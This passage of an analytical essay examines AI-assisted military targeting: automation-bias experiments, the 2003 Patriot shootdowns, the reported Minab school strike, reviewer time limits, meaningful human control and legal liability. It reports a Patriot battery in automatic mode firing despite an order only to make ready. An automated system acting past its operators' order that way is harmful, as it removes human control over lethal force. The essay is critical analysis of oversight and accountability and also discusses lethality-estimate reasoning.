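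If a program proposes 1,000 targets, 50 of them wrong, and reviewers reject 30 of those 50, they have caught 60% of the errors. But the force knows only that they rejected 30 targets, and it can't calculate the rate without finding the 20 errors they missed. The best measurements therefore come from experiments in which researchers plant the errors themselves.

### Experiments on automation bias

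Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave students a simulated flying task, some with a computer that monitored the gauges and some without. When the computer failed to report an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When it gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though other, completely reliable instruments contradicted it. These figures cover only the events the computer got wrong, so they don't show whether it did more harm than good overall.

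Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, applied the idea to weapons. In *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004), she argued that people tend not to look for contradictory information once a computer has given them a solution, and that time pressure makes this worse. Much of her work concerned the Tomahawk, a cruise missile that operators can redirect in flight. Cummings and Guerlain (2007) asked 42 US Navy personnel to supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles and redirect them to urgent targets while handling other tasks. Their performance and awareness of the situation were significantly worse with 16 missiles. The results suggested that performance drops once an operator is busy more than about 70% of the time.

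The participants in the 2007 experiment came from the service that fires Tomahawks, and their task of choosing which missile to send to a new target is close to the assignment problem that weaponeering software solves. But the experiment measured overload, so it doesn't show how often an officer would accept a wrong recommendation.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested how readily 9,000 adults in nine countries accepted advice. Participants judged whether an aircraft in an image was friendly or hostile, received advice from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Task difficulty, participants' self-confidence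 and the description of the adviser's competence also affected the results.

These participants were members of the public who faced no consequences for a mistake, so the study can't predict an error rate for a trained staff. It does give armies a reason to worry that short courses might move officers from distrusting AI to relying on it too much.

Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to tell enemies from civilians in briefly displayed images and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell substantially. Unlike this random advice, a real system's advice would be right more often than chance, so deferring to it would sometimes correct a person's mistake.

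Evidence on language models comes mainly from other professions. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 physicians who had already taken a course on using AI diagnosed written cases with help from a version of ChatGPT. Those who received only sound advice scored about 85%, and those whose advice contained deliberate errors in some cases scored about 73%.

None of these experiments tested weaponeers at work, and a lethality estimate may be harder to review than an image or a diagnosis. A reviewer who knows aircraft can sometimes see that an image is mislabeled, but an incorrect probability of 0.925 looks as reasonable as the correct value of 0.78. To find the error, the reviewer would have to question the inputs or repeat the calculation, which takes much longer than approving the answer.

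### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects by radar and fires missiles at those it classifies as threats. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 to 23 March. According to the British board of inquiry, the Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, flying straight at the battery. The criteria for that classification were too broad. The Patriot's crew saw only a symbol on a screen. They sent the coded radio query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They had about one minute to decide, and fired in what they believed was self-defence. Both men on board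 the Tornado died.

The crew's check could not distinguish an enemy missile from a friendly aircraft with a broken transmitter, because neither would have answered the query. The battery was still waiting for some of its communications equipment, so it had little information about wider air traffic. The inquiry found that the crew had been trained on generic threats but not to recognise false alarms.

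Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the radar for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, but nobody was hurt.

On 2 April, a Patriot battery near Karbala classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot, Nathan White. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the officer in charge had ordered the launchers to be made ready, not to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. Cummings wrote in 2006 that Patriot operators had only ten seconds to veto a computer's solution.

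*Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) lists trust in the system as a contributing factor in the Patriot losses. It describes how trust builds with continuous use until people hand over responsibility without noticing and turn their attention elsewhere. This explanation fits the loss of the Tornado better than that of the F/A-18. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed a wrong classification. In the F/A-18 case, at Karbala, the order was to wait, but the system fired anyway because of its settings.

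In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, pointed to another cause: coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the main campaign, while Iraq made only nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriots engaged. If the system had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so almost a third of its alarms would have been false. A crew told that the system is wrong once in 10,000 times would have no reason to expect so many false alarms. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

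### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. American forces were attacking a neighboring naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

Counts of the dead from the school strike differ. *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, 2026) cites Iranian state media's count of 168 children and 14 teachers. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) notes that Iranian authorities told The New York Times that at least 175 people died. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* cites Amnesty International's count of 156, including 120 children. A Bloomberg report from October, published in The Straits Times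 as *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

The school building had once been part of the naval base. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports that it was less than 100 yards from the base and that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. By 2016 the school also had its own entrance, and a satellite image from December 2025 showed dozens of people apparently playing in the courtyard. Sources briefed on the preliminary findings told Cohen and colleagues that US Central Command nevertheless created the target coordinates from outdated information that the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied.

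An analyst recorded signs of the change as early as 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.

According to a CNN report from July, summarised in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), the target-development software flagged records that needed rechecking, but commanders who wanted to move quickly set the alerts aside. Analysts had been updating mobile and more threatening targets first, which left fixed sites largely unverified. Two of CNN's sources said the decision to go ahead contributed directly to the strike on the school.

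Almost all of this comes from unnamed officials, because the Pentagon has not published its findings. In its latest official statement, in October 2026, the Pentagon said the investigation was ongoing and it had no updates to announce. Sources told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months, and that advisers to the defence secretary intended to hold it until after the November elections at the earliest.

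TRT World's *'One of the most devastating military errors'* reports that in March officials were still examining whether AI tools could have played a role in the attack on the school. By September, Bloomberg reported that investigators had found over-reliance on AI to be one of the causes, along with flawed intelligence and old imagery. The staff was using Maven to process intelligence and help with planning. The New Indian Express notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school.

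AI reportedly contributed to the attack, but nobody has publicly demonstrated this. The wrong classification was in the database before any program used it, and a staff working without AI could have copied the same record. AI may still have made the error more likely to lead to an attack by letting the staff assemble targets faster than analysts could update the records. To judge this, outsiders would need the logs, including records of what Maven displayed about the site, whether it ranked the site as a target, and how long anyone looked at it.

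Minab is also a poor example of people simply deferring to a machine. If CNN's sources are right, part of the software correctly warned that the records were old, and people overrode the warning.

### How much time reviewers have

If 20 people split the 1,000 recommendations an hour claimed for Maven, they would have 72 seconds for each. The number of people comes from a claim about army exercises and the hourly rate from a separate claim about the system's capacity, so the result does not describe any known unit. The calculation also assumes that nobody pauses and that only one person looks at each recommendation.

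| How the 20 people work | Time per recommendation |
|---|---|
| One person checks each item, without pauses | 72 seconds |
| One person checks each item and is busy 70% of the time | 50 seconds |
| Two people check each item separately, without pauses | 36 seconds |
| Two people check each item separately and are busy 70% of the time | 25 seconds |

The last figure is close to the 20 seconds that an Israeli officer said he spent on each target in Gaza. If each check took ten minutes, the force would need about 167 people working at once.

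The result is very different if people review only the targets that the force goes on to attack. At the reported rate of about 340 strikes a day in Iran, twenty people working 12-hour shifts would have about 42 minutes for each target. A commander who wants real review can therefore let software discard weak candidates and have people review the rest, but the reviewers would never see a good target that the software had wrongly discarded.

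Reviewers can also spend less time on easy cases. If 90 out of 100 recommendations take 30 seconds each, the other ten can have seven and a half minutes each within the same 72-second average. But somebody has to know which ten are difficult, and a building listed as part of a military base for over a decade would probably look easy.

Extra time helps little if a reviewer lacks the right information. A reviewer who spent forty-two minutes rereading an outdated record would not discover a school that a recent image might reveal in one minute.

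*Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's notice of a congressional hearing on 16 September, warned that military AI might erode human control over "life-and-death decisions". Witnesses told the hearing that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

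The five witnesses included Steven Feldstein, who had criticised leaders for confusing the speed of targeting with victory, and Joe Chapa, who had questioned what "in the loop" means. Two others came from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, which had already condemned the Minab strike. The witnesses' warnings agree with the experiments, but only the military has the records that would show how long its reviewers take and how often they reject a recommendation. *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026) reports that a week later, Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials, concerned that the Pentagon had put adopting AI ahead of governing it and that this may have led to faulty operations.

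### Ways to make review stronger

The most useful improvement is probably to give reviewers evidence that the machine did not use. Suppose two checks each catch 60% of wrong targets. If they fail independently, 16% of the errors get past both, but if they rely on the same record and miss the same errors, 40% do. In that case the second check raises confidence without catching any more errors. The Dutch officer who could veto the Hawija strike was in roughly this position, because he relied on the same intelligence as the planners.

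The Pentagon's targeting doctrine of April 2026, quoted by NDTV, says AI is expected to help corroborate target data by comparing it across several platforms. This works only if the platforms collected their data separately. Five systems that copied the same outdated entry would agree and still be wrong. At Minab, a program that connected the analyst's 2019 note to the main database would have been more useful than one that confirmed the database entry.

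A forced delay gives people time to think before they see or accept the machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think*. Designs that made participants decide before seeing the advice, or wait for it, reduced over-reliance more than explaining the advice did. Participants liked those designs least, so officers under pressure might well look for ways around them.

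A crew with a minute to stop a missile cannot delay. An attacker loses much less by delaying a strike on a building, because the building will still be there the next day, though the attack may no longer be a surprise. By that reasoning, strikes on the fixed sites in Iran were the easiest to delay until an analyst had checked the targets.

Software can also display its uncertainty, preferably in terms that a reviewer can act on, such as "last verified in 2013" rather than "confidence 0.8". But warnings alone may not change anything, as the alerts on the Iranian records show. A stronger design would block an old record until somebody had checked it, or require a named officer to give a reason for going ahead. It would have to do this sparingly, because people who see a warning on every target soon stop reading them.

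Training helps most if it includes the machine's mistakes. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had trained to recognize threats but not false alarms, and the physicians' course on AI did not prevent their errors. Instructors could plant wrong targets in exercises, measure how many each team catches and show the team what it missed.

Planting errors would also show how many errors reviewers catch, which their rejection rate does not. A reviewer who rejects 5% of proposals may be catching every error or rejecting good targets at random. Alternatively, a separate team could slowly examine a random sample of approved targets before the attack. If 5% of approvals are wrong, a sample of 100 will almost certainly include at least one error. If 0.5% are wrong, there is about a 60% chance that the sample will include none, so an audit that finds no errors can't prove that they are rare.

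All of these measures need staff. Straight Arrow News cites a ProPublica report that the administration had eliminated around 90% of the Pentagon's work on reducing civilian harm, which once involved about 200 people. Central Command's team fell from ten people to one, although officials later refilled a few posts.

### The comparison with unaided judgment

Defenders of AI targeting can fairly reply that people also make terrible mistakes without it, as the misidentified family home in Mosul shows. Evidence that reviewers miss a machine's errors doesn't show that they would have done better without the machine.

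A trial comparing people with machines on the same cases would therefore also have to test people reviewing the machine's choices. Suppose people alone choose the wrong target 10% of the time, the machine alone 4%, and the machine with human review 3%. The reviewers catch only a quarter of the machine's errors, but the combination is still the most accurate of the three.

The number of mistaken strikes also depends on the number of attacks. If a staff working without software can prepare 100 attacks in a week, a 10% error rate means 10 strikes on wrong targets. If software lets the same staff prepare 400, a 3% error rate means 12. More people may die by mistake even though the error rate has fallen by more than two-thirds.

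## What meaningful human control requires

A reviewer who catches hardly any of a machine's mistakes can still satisfy a rule that a person must approve every attack. Many people who work on autonomous weapons therefore want a stricter standard, called meaningful human control. It requires people to have real and not merely formal control over the use of force, though its supporters disagree about what makes control real.

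### Where the phrase came from

The British disarmament group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate. Its *Killer Robots* (2013), a commentary on British policy, argued that international law should require such control over each individual attack. Earlier documents had mentioned human control, but Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit the group with making it central.

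The British government already held that its weapons would always remain under human control. In a briefing for members of parliament, Article 36 (2015) replied that this control had to be more than a person pressing a button when a computer prompts them to. The briefing concerned autonomous weapons, but the point applies equally to an officer who approves whatever a decision-support system recommends.

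### Three accounts of the standard

Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for diplomats in Geneva, began with two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. And a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not have control in any substantive sense. Article 36's summary of the paper lists four conditions:

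- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
- The user has accurate information about the intended outcome, how the technology works and where it will operate.
- People can act, and intervene, in time.
- Somebody is accountable.

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, in a 2015 primer for the Washington think tank CNAS, argue that meaningful human control requires operators to make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon. Operators must also know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether the attack is lawful. Finally, the weapon must be properly designed and tested, and its operators must be trained. On this account, people exercise much of their control before the attack, through design, testing and training.

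In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two abstract conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the whole system, including its human members, to respond to the relevant facts around it and to the moral reasons that matter to the people who design and use it. Tracing requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold that person responsible for its effects.

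### One recommendation under each account

Suppose a program recommends attacking a building at night with five weapons. It forecasts a 92.5% chance of success and one civilian casualty. With ten minutes to decide, the commander consults a legal adviser, judges that the target justifies one casualty, and approves the attack.

The commander does not know which assumptions produced these figures. The program treated the target's location as certain, although the analysts are only 80% sure of it. It also took the number of people in the offices next door from a table of typical nighttime occupancy. Families who fled the fighting are sleeping in those offices, and an analyst on the staff has a report about them. With the correct number of people, the program would forecast ten casualties.

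This commander does more than press a button, because weighing one casualty against the target is an evaluative judgment. But the attack the commander is judging differs from the one about to happen.

Under Roff and Moyes's conditions, the commander has enough time and is accountable, but the technology is not transparent and the information is wrong. Horowitz and Scharre's account gives the same result for a slightly different reason. The commander decides consciously but knows too little to judge proportionality. Training alone might have fixed this, because a commander who had learned that the table covers only ordinary nights might have asked who was in the offices, even if the screen showed nothing about it.

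One can test the tracking condition by changing a fact and seeing whether the result changes. The commander would refuse to kill ten civilians, but the program makes the same recommendation whether or not the families are there, and the commander approves it either way. The system therefore fails the condition, because it does not respond to a reason its user cares about. It probably fails the tracing condition too, because the commander accepts responsibility without understanding the program, and the programmer who understands it has never heard of this attack.

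Now suppose a weaponeer read the analyst's report, corrected the number of people and found a weapon that would spare most of them. The screen again shows one casualty, this time correctly, and the commander approves without knowing any of this.

| Account | Nobody checked the assumptions | A weaponeer corrected them, but the commander doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Roff and Moyes | Fails on transparency and information | Doubtful, because the program is still opaque to the person deciding |
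| Horowitz and Scharre | Fails on information | Probably passes, if the commander is trained and the figures suffice to judge lawfulness |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Fails on tracking, and probably on tracing | Probably passes, because the system responded to the families and the weaponeer understands it |

All three accounts hold that human approval is not enough for meaningful control, and all count work done before the attack as part of control. They differ over who has to understand the estimate and whether anyone has to approve the particular attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could accept a weapon that chose its own targets if it reliably broke off its attack when civilians appeared and somebody understood it well enough to answer for it. Article 36 also allows some autonomous weapons, but wants legal limits on what, where and for how long they may attack, and warns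 against treating an off switch as a solution in itself.

### Control across the targeting process

Ekelhof (2019), a legal scholar who has studied military targeting, argues in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* that the debate tends to picture one operator facing one weapon. In practice, many people already share control of an attack. A pilot who bombs a planned target may never see it, and relies on what analysts, weaponeers, lawyers and commanders did earlier. If meaningful human control required the last person involved to understand everything, many ordinary air attacks would fail the standard. On this view, the second version of the invented case describes how a competent staff normally works.

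She is right about how staffs work, but when control is shared, sometimes nobody has the relevant part of it. Cummings, whose experiments with Tomahawk operators are discussed above, describes two such accidents in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away. The Central Intelligence Agency had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the review process missed the error.

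In 1994 American fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. A controller on a radar aircraft had given the helicopters permission to enter the area, but the controller on the same aircraft who was talking to the fighter pilots didn't know that. One investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed to the accident.

The staff in the first version of the invented case has the same problem as the radar aircraft, because somebody knows about the families but the person who needs to know does not. Ekelhof's argument therefore implies that the standard should instead require a force to be able to name, for each important assumption, a person who checked it and could have stopped the attack.

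### Whether people can still exercise moral judgment

In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Schwarz doubts that people working inside AI-enabled weapon systems can exercise the judgment that control requires. In her account, moral agents must see themselves as such, know enough to foresee what may happen, and reach decisions by their own reasoning, free of undue influence. She argues that these systems undermine all three conditions.

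The first is cognitive. People reason either quickly and automatically or slowly and deliberately. Fast computer systems encourage automatic reasoning, which ignores doubt and missing evidence. Experience might correct this, but frequent software updates can make an operator's understanding of the system outdated.

The second problem is epistemic. A program can use only what somebody has turned into data, and it may rely on features no person would choose. Schwarz cites a program that learned to tell wolves from dogs by detecting snow in the background. An officer who gets a questionable order from a human commander usually knows something about that commander's training and prejudices, and can object, but has no comparable knowledge of the program.

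The third is temporal, because the system works faster than anyone can deliberate, and its predictions and recommendations create pressure to act. Schwarz fears that people who use such systems to avoid difficult moral decisions will gradually lose the ability to make them. She still thinks meaningful human control is useful as a legal concept, because it can secure a minimum of human involvement.

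One reply is that people without machines are not ideal moral agents either. In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, points to time pressure, stress, hunger and lack of sleep. He believes that designers can build suitable human oversight into autonomous weapons, and he opposes new international restrictions on them. He gives reasons to expect that algorithms would apply the law of war better than people do, but no test results to show it.

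A better reply is that Schwarz's three problems vary from system to system. A program that multiplies probabilities and looks up occupancy in a table can list every input, but a neural network's vehicle labels are harder to explain. The commander in the invented case could also take an hour to decide if the building will still be there. Schwarz's argument is much more convincing for identifications that machine learning makes in seconds. Her fear that moral skills will decay is plausible, but the research she cites measures automation bias, not the decay of those skills.

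### Certification instead of control

Cummings thinks meaningful human control may be a red herring. If it means that a person launches the weapon, someone 4,000 miles away can do that, which hardly seems meaningful to her. If it means that a person watches the weapon until impact, that person must absorb too much information in seconds, under stress. Even an attentive operator needs about half a second to see a problem and react.

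She would replace control with "meaningful human certification" at two levels. At the strategic level, a senior person certifies that a target is legitimate and states under what conditions. At the design level, the maker and the armed forces prove by rigorous testing that the weapon identifies and engages targets better than people would in similar circumstances. In 2019 she judged that the Tomahawk met this standard for fixed, well-mapped targets, and that weapons relying on machine learning to recognise moving targets did not. If such weapons proved better than people, she thinks armed forces would be obliged to use them.

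The great advantage of certification is that a weapon can fail it, but passing convincingly takes a lot of evidence. If the standard is an error rate below 1%, a weapon has to complete about 300 independent trials without a mistake before testers can be 95% confident that it qualifies. Those trials also have to resemble the war in which forces will use the weapon. Cummings acknowledges that engineers can't yet predict the mistakes learning systems will make in unforeseen conditions.

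A certified program could still have produced the wrong forecast in the invented case, because its arithmetic was sound but its input was wrong. At the strategic level, the commander might have prevented the attack by certifying the target only on condition that the offices were nearly empty, if someone had then checked, but those steps would themselves be human control. Testing also can't certify the value judgment that a target is worth one casualty. Cummings leaves that judgment to people too, so she is closer to Horowitz and Scharre than her paper's title suggests.

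### Whether the phrase is too vague

Engineers can't design or test a system against a phrase that people read in different ways. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), notes that people soon dropped "over individual attacks" from Article 36's wording on meaningful human control. The shorter phrase could mean control over weapon systems, over their critical functions or over attacks. A government could satisfy the first reading with a good procurement process and still repeatedly fail to control attacks during a war.

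Article 36 (2016) answered that it had always presented "meaningful human control" as a way to structure debate. That is a fair defence of a slogan for diplomats, and legal standards often contain vague words, as the dispute over "excessive" civilian harm shows. The rival phrases, such as the American "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the UN draft's "context-appropriate" judgement, are no more precise. But none of these phrases helps a commander who has to decide whether to approve an attack, or the person designing the screen the commander uses. They need "meaningful human control" turned into requirements that an inspector could check.

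### What the public accepts

Public opinion is one possible basis for setting the standard. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports an online survey conducted by the polling company Ipsos between late January and early March 2026. It covered 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1, "not at all appropriate", to 7, "completely appropriate". The uses differed in whether they involved lethal force and in how much they left to the machine.

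The table gives the simple average of the nine national means for each use.

| | Decision support | Person in the loop | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-lethal | Finding supply routes in satellite images: 5.27 | Recommending evacuation routes: 5.15 | Drones that jam enemy communications: 5.10 |
| Lethal | Identifying targets for future air strikes: 5.05 | Suggesting attack options during combat: 4.92 | Destroying enemy units without human intervention: 4.51 |

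In every country, people rated the non-lethal uses higher on average than the lethal ones, and autonomous destruction lowest. Its mean rating ranged from 3.89 in the United Kingdom to 5.06 in Taiwan, and only the British mean was below 4, the middle of the scale. Belief that AI benefits society best predicted support for the six uses together, followed by hawkish views on military force. Moral opposition to lethal autonomy made almost no difference to overall support, but it lowered support for autonomous destruction.

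The survey shows that people care about human control over lethal force, but it doesn't show how much control they want. Average agreement with the statement that machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control ranged from 5.49 in China to 6.17 in Germany. Taken literally, that statement would rule out a system that destroys enemy units by itself, yet most national averages for such a system were on the favourable side of the scale. The wording may explain part of this inconsistency, because the question described a "defence system".

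In France, about a third of respondents gave no rating for autonomous destruction, compared with about a tenth in China. The survey did not cover Ukraine or other active war zones, and Jungherr and colleagues advise caution in comparing national averages.

The use closest to the invented case is suggesting attack options, which respondents on average found acceptable. But respondents were not told whether the officer would understand the suggestion, and accounts of meaningful human control differ on whether the officer must. Even a clear majority would not settle what meaningful human control requires, because an officer who approved an unexplained estimate with voters' support would still not know about the families in the offices. The people with the most at stake live near the targets, and hardly any of them are likely to have been among the respondents.

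### What a person needs to know about a lethality estimate

A person has only nominal control over an estimate if they would make the same decision whether its assumptions were true or false. A commander therefore needs to know which assumptions would change the decision if they were wrong, and how wrong they would have to be.

Suppose the commander in the invented case wants at least a 70% chance of success and would accept no more than three civilian casualties. The staff can then calculate how far each assumption could change, with the others unchanged, before the strike no longer met both requirements.

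| Assumption | Value the program used | Commander would refuse if it were | Staff's best information |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the affected part of the offices | 4 | Above 12 | About 40 |
| Chance that the location is right | 100% | Below about 76% | 80% |
| Chance that each weapon works | 90% | Below about 48% | 90% |

The commander can ignore small errors in the weapon's reliability, but needs to know about the offices. Certainty about the location is close enough to its limit to justify checking it again. The limits also interact. If the location is only 80% certain, the attack falls short once the weapon's reliability drops below about 76%. The commander can use all of this without understanding the formula. Article 36 similarly says that users of autonomous weapons need a "functional understanding" of what will trigger force in the place where they use them.

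The commander also needs to know the damage criterion, who chose it, and the source and age of each important input. A commander who is told only "one casualty" is less likely to question the occupancy figure than one who also sees "four people, from a standard table, not checked for this building." The staff should list the dangers the estimate leaves out and any differences between current conditions and those the data reflect.

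Knowing all this gives commanders control only if they have another option. When Deptula commanded the force patrolling northern Iraq's no-fly zone, Iraqi troops placed air-defence weapons close to sites protected by the law of war. He ordered attacks with inert bombs, which contain no explosive. Somebody had to know that the explosion, not the impact, endangered the protected sites. A program that listed only explosive bombs would have hidden that option, even if its figures were well explained.

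A force could use an exercise to test whether its commanders have this kind of control. Half of them would receive the recommendation with four people in the offices and half with forty, and the staff would enter the number where they normally record such facts. If both groups approved the attack equally often, their approval would not be controlling the harm to civilians. The test would also show whether the problem was the screen, the staff or the time available. It can cover only assumptions that someone has thought to list, so an analyst who hears about families in the offices also needs a quick way to reach the commander and stop the attack.

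## Who answers for a wrong estimate

If an attack based on a wrong estimate kills people nobody meant to kill, several people have usually contributed to the mistake. An invented case shows how hard it can be to decide who should answer for it.

A company develops a program that forecasts civilian deaths and tests it on 100 past attacks. For the 95 attacks in open country and industrial areas, the program forecasts 190 deaths, which matches the actual number. For the five attacks in dense housing, it forecasts 10 deaths, but 40 people died. The company reports only the totals, 200 forecast deaths against 230 actual ones, which is an error of 13%. A military lawyer reviews and approves the program. A year later, a weaponeer uses it to plan an attack on a command post in a crowded neighbourhood, and it forecasts three deaths. The commander judges that the command post justifies three deaths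 and orders the attack. Twelve people die. The commander would not have ordered the attack if the program had forecast twelve deaths.

### Who owes the duty of precaution

The precautions in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, such as verifying the target, fall mainly on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The commander decides on the attack, and the weaponeer probably counts as planning it, because choosing the weapon is part of the plan. The phrase is hard to apply to the developer and the reviewer, who finished their work before anyone had thought of the attack.

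The article doesn't specify who must call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. In *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, Quéguiner (2006) argues that the duty binds everyone involved, including the people carrying out the attack. If a tank driver with orders to destroy a bridge sees a crowd of civilians sheltering under it, the driver must at least pause and ask for confirmation. In April 1999, NATO planners attacking a convoy in Yugoslavia began to doubt that it was military. They suspended the attack for more than 20 minutes, sent a slower aircraft to look, and called off the operation when its pilot reported civilian vehicles.

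Article 57 requires people to use the best means reasonably available to them, so a wrong estimate does not in itself breach it. Quéguiner adds that there are as many levels of liability as links in the chain, so an intelligence service must answer for unreliable information it passes on. The same reasoning could cover a military office that supplies unreliable software. But a person can breach a duty of precaution without committing a crime.

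### The reasonable commander

Courts judge a commander by what a reasonable person would have expected at the time. A widely used version of this test comes from *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), in which the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) tried a general who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. The judges asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making sensible use of the "information available", could have foreseen excessive harm to civilians. The case concerned a campaign of sniping and shelling against civilians, so it did not test how the standard applies to a commander who made an honest but wrong estimate.

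Information "available" to a commander includes more than what is on the commander's screen. At a meeting of experts held by the ICRC, nobody disputed that commanders must actively seek relevant information that they can reasonably get. The experts generally agreed that commanders must also consult specialists who are reasonably available, although some doubted that the law obliges armed forces to employ them. One warning from the meeting, which applies directly to software, was that commanders may not ignore expected harm that is hard to measure just because damage estimates look precise.

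In the invented case, the commander probably acted reasonably the first time, since the program had passed its review and nothing suggested the forecast was wrong. That defence weakens with each attack because, as the experts pointed out, past experience makes later harm more foreseeable. If the same staff has already carried out four attacks in dense housing, each forecast to kill about three people but killing about twelve, a reasonable commander would no longer believe the fifth forecast.

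### What a legal review has to test

Article 36 of *Additional Protocol I of 1977* (ICRC, 1977) requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether using it would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". It doesn't prescribe a procedure or require the state to publish the result.

It also doesn't mention software. If an autonomous weapon breaks off attacks based on a forecast of civilian harm, the program that makes the forecast is part of the weapon, so the review has to cover it. A program that only advises a staff is a harder case. A government could argue that it injures nobody and is therefore no more a weapon than a map is. Others could argue that a program that helps determine how a force attacks is part of its method of warfare. Even if the program isn't covered by the review, Article 57 gives the state a reason to test it, because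 a force that relies on untested forecasts has hardly taken all feasible precautions.

The words "in some or all circumstances" suggest testing the program separately in different circumstances. The reviewer in the invented case asked whether it was accurate overall, but should have asked where it was inaccurate. Separate results for dense housing would have shown that actual deaths there were four times the forecast. Five attacks are too few to establish the exact factor, but enough to justify barring the program from dense housing until there is more data.

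A review should also measure overestimates and underestimates separately, since they can cancel out across settings and make the average look good. It should include trials with ordinary users under realistic time pressure, because a tired officer may accept a wrong estimate that an expert would question. Reviewers have to repeat it when the developer changes the model or the force moves to a new kind of terrain. An approval limited to "version 3, outside dense housing" gives the weaponeer much more protection than one for the program as a whole.

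### Where individual criminal law runs out

Additional Protocol I makes a disproportionate attack a war crime only if the attacker acts wilfully and "in the knowledge that such attack will cause excessive loss of life". The commander expected three deaths and so lacked that knowledge. In Galić, the ICTY held that "wilfully" includes recklessness, which means knowingly accepting a risk, but excludes negligence.

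Heller, a law professor who advises the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), goes further in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He argues that an honest mistake of fact rules out a conviction even if it was grossly negligent. The Galić judgment is stricter about attacks aimed at civilians, because it allows a conviction if the attacker "should have been aware" that they were civilians. That difference could matter if software had labelled a family home as a headquarters, but it matters less in the invented case, where the target was military and only the forecast was wrong.

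Criminal liability therefore depends on what each person knew:

| Who | Mistake in the invented case | What could make it a war crime | What remains otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Reported only the totals | Knowing that the program would lead to excessive deaths and supplying it anyway | Loss of the contract, perhaps a civil claim |
| Reviewer | Did not ask for results by setting | Knowing the same and approving it anyway | Discipline |
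| Weaponeer | Passed on the forecast | Knowing that the attack would kill far too many people and concealing it | Discipline or retraining |
| Commander | Relied on the forecast | Knowing that the deaths would be excessive | Discipline or loss of command |

Heller gives a similar example, in which an autonomous weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it didn't know about this weakness, but the programmer did. Heller argues that a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting, so somebody would still be accountable.

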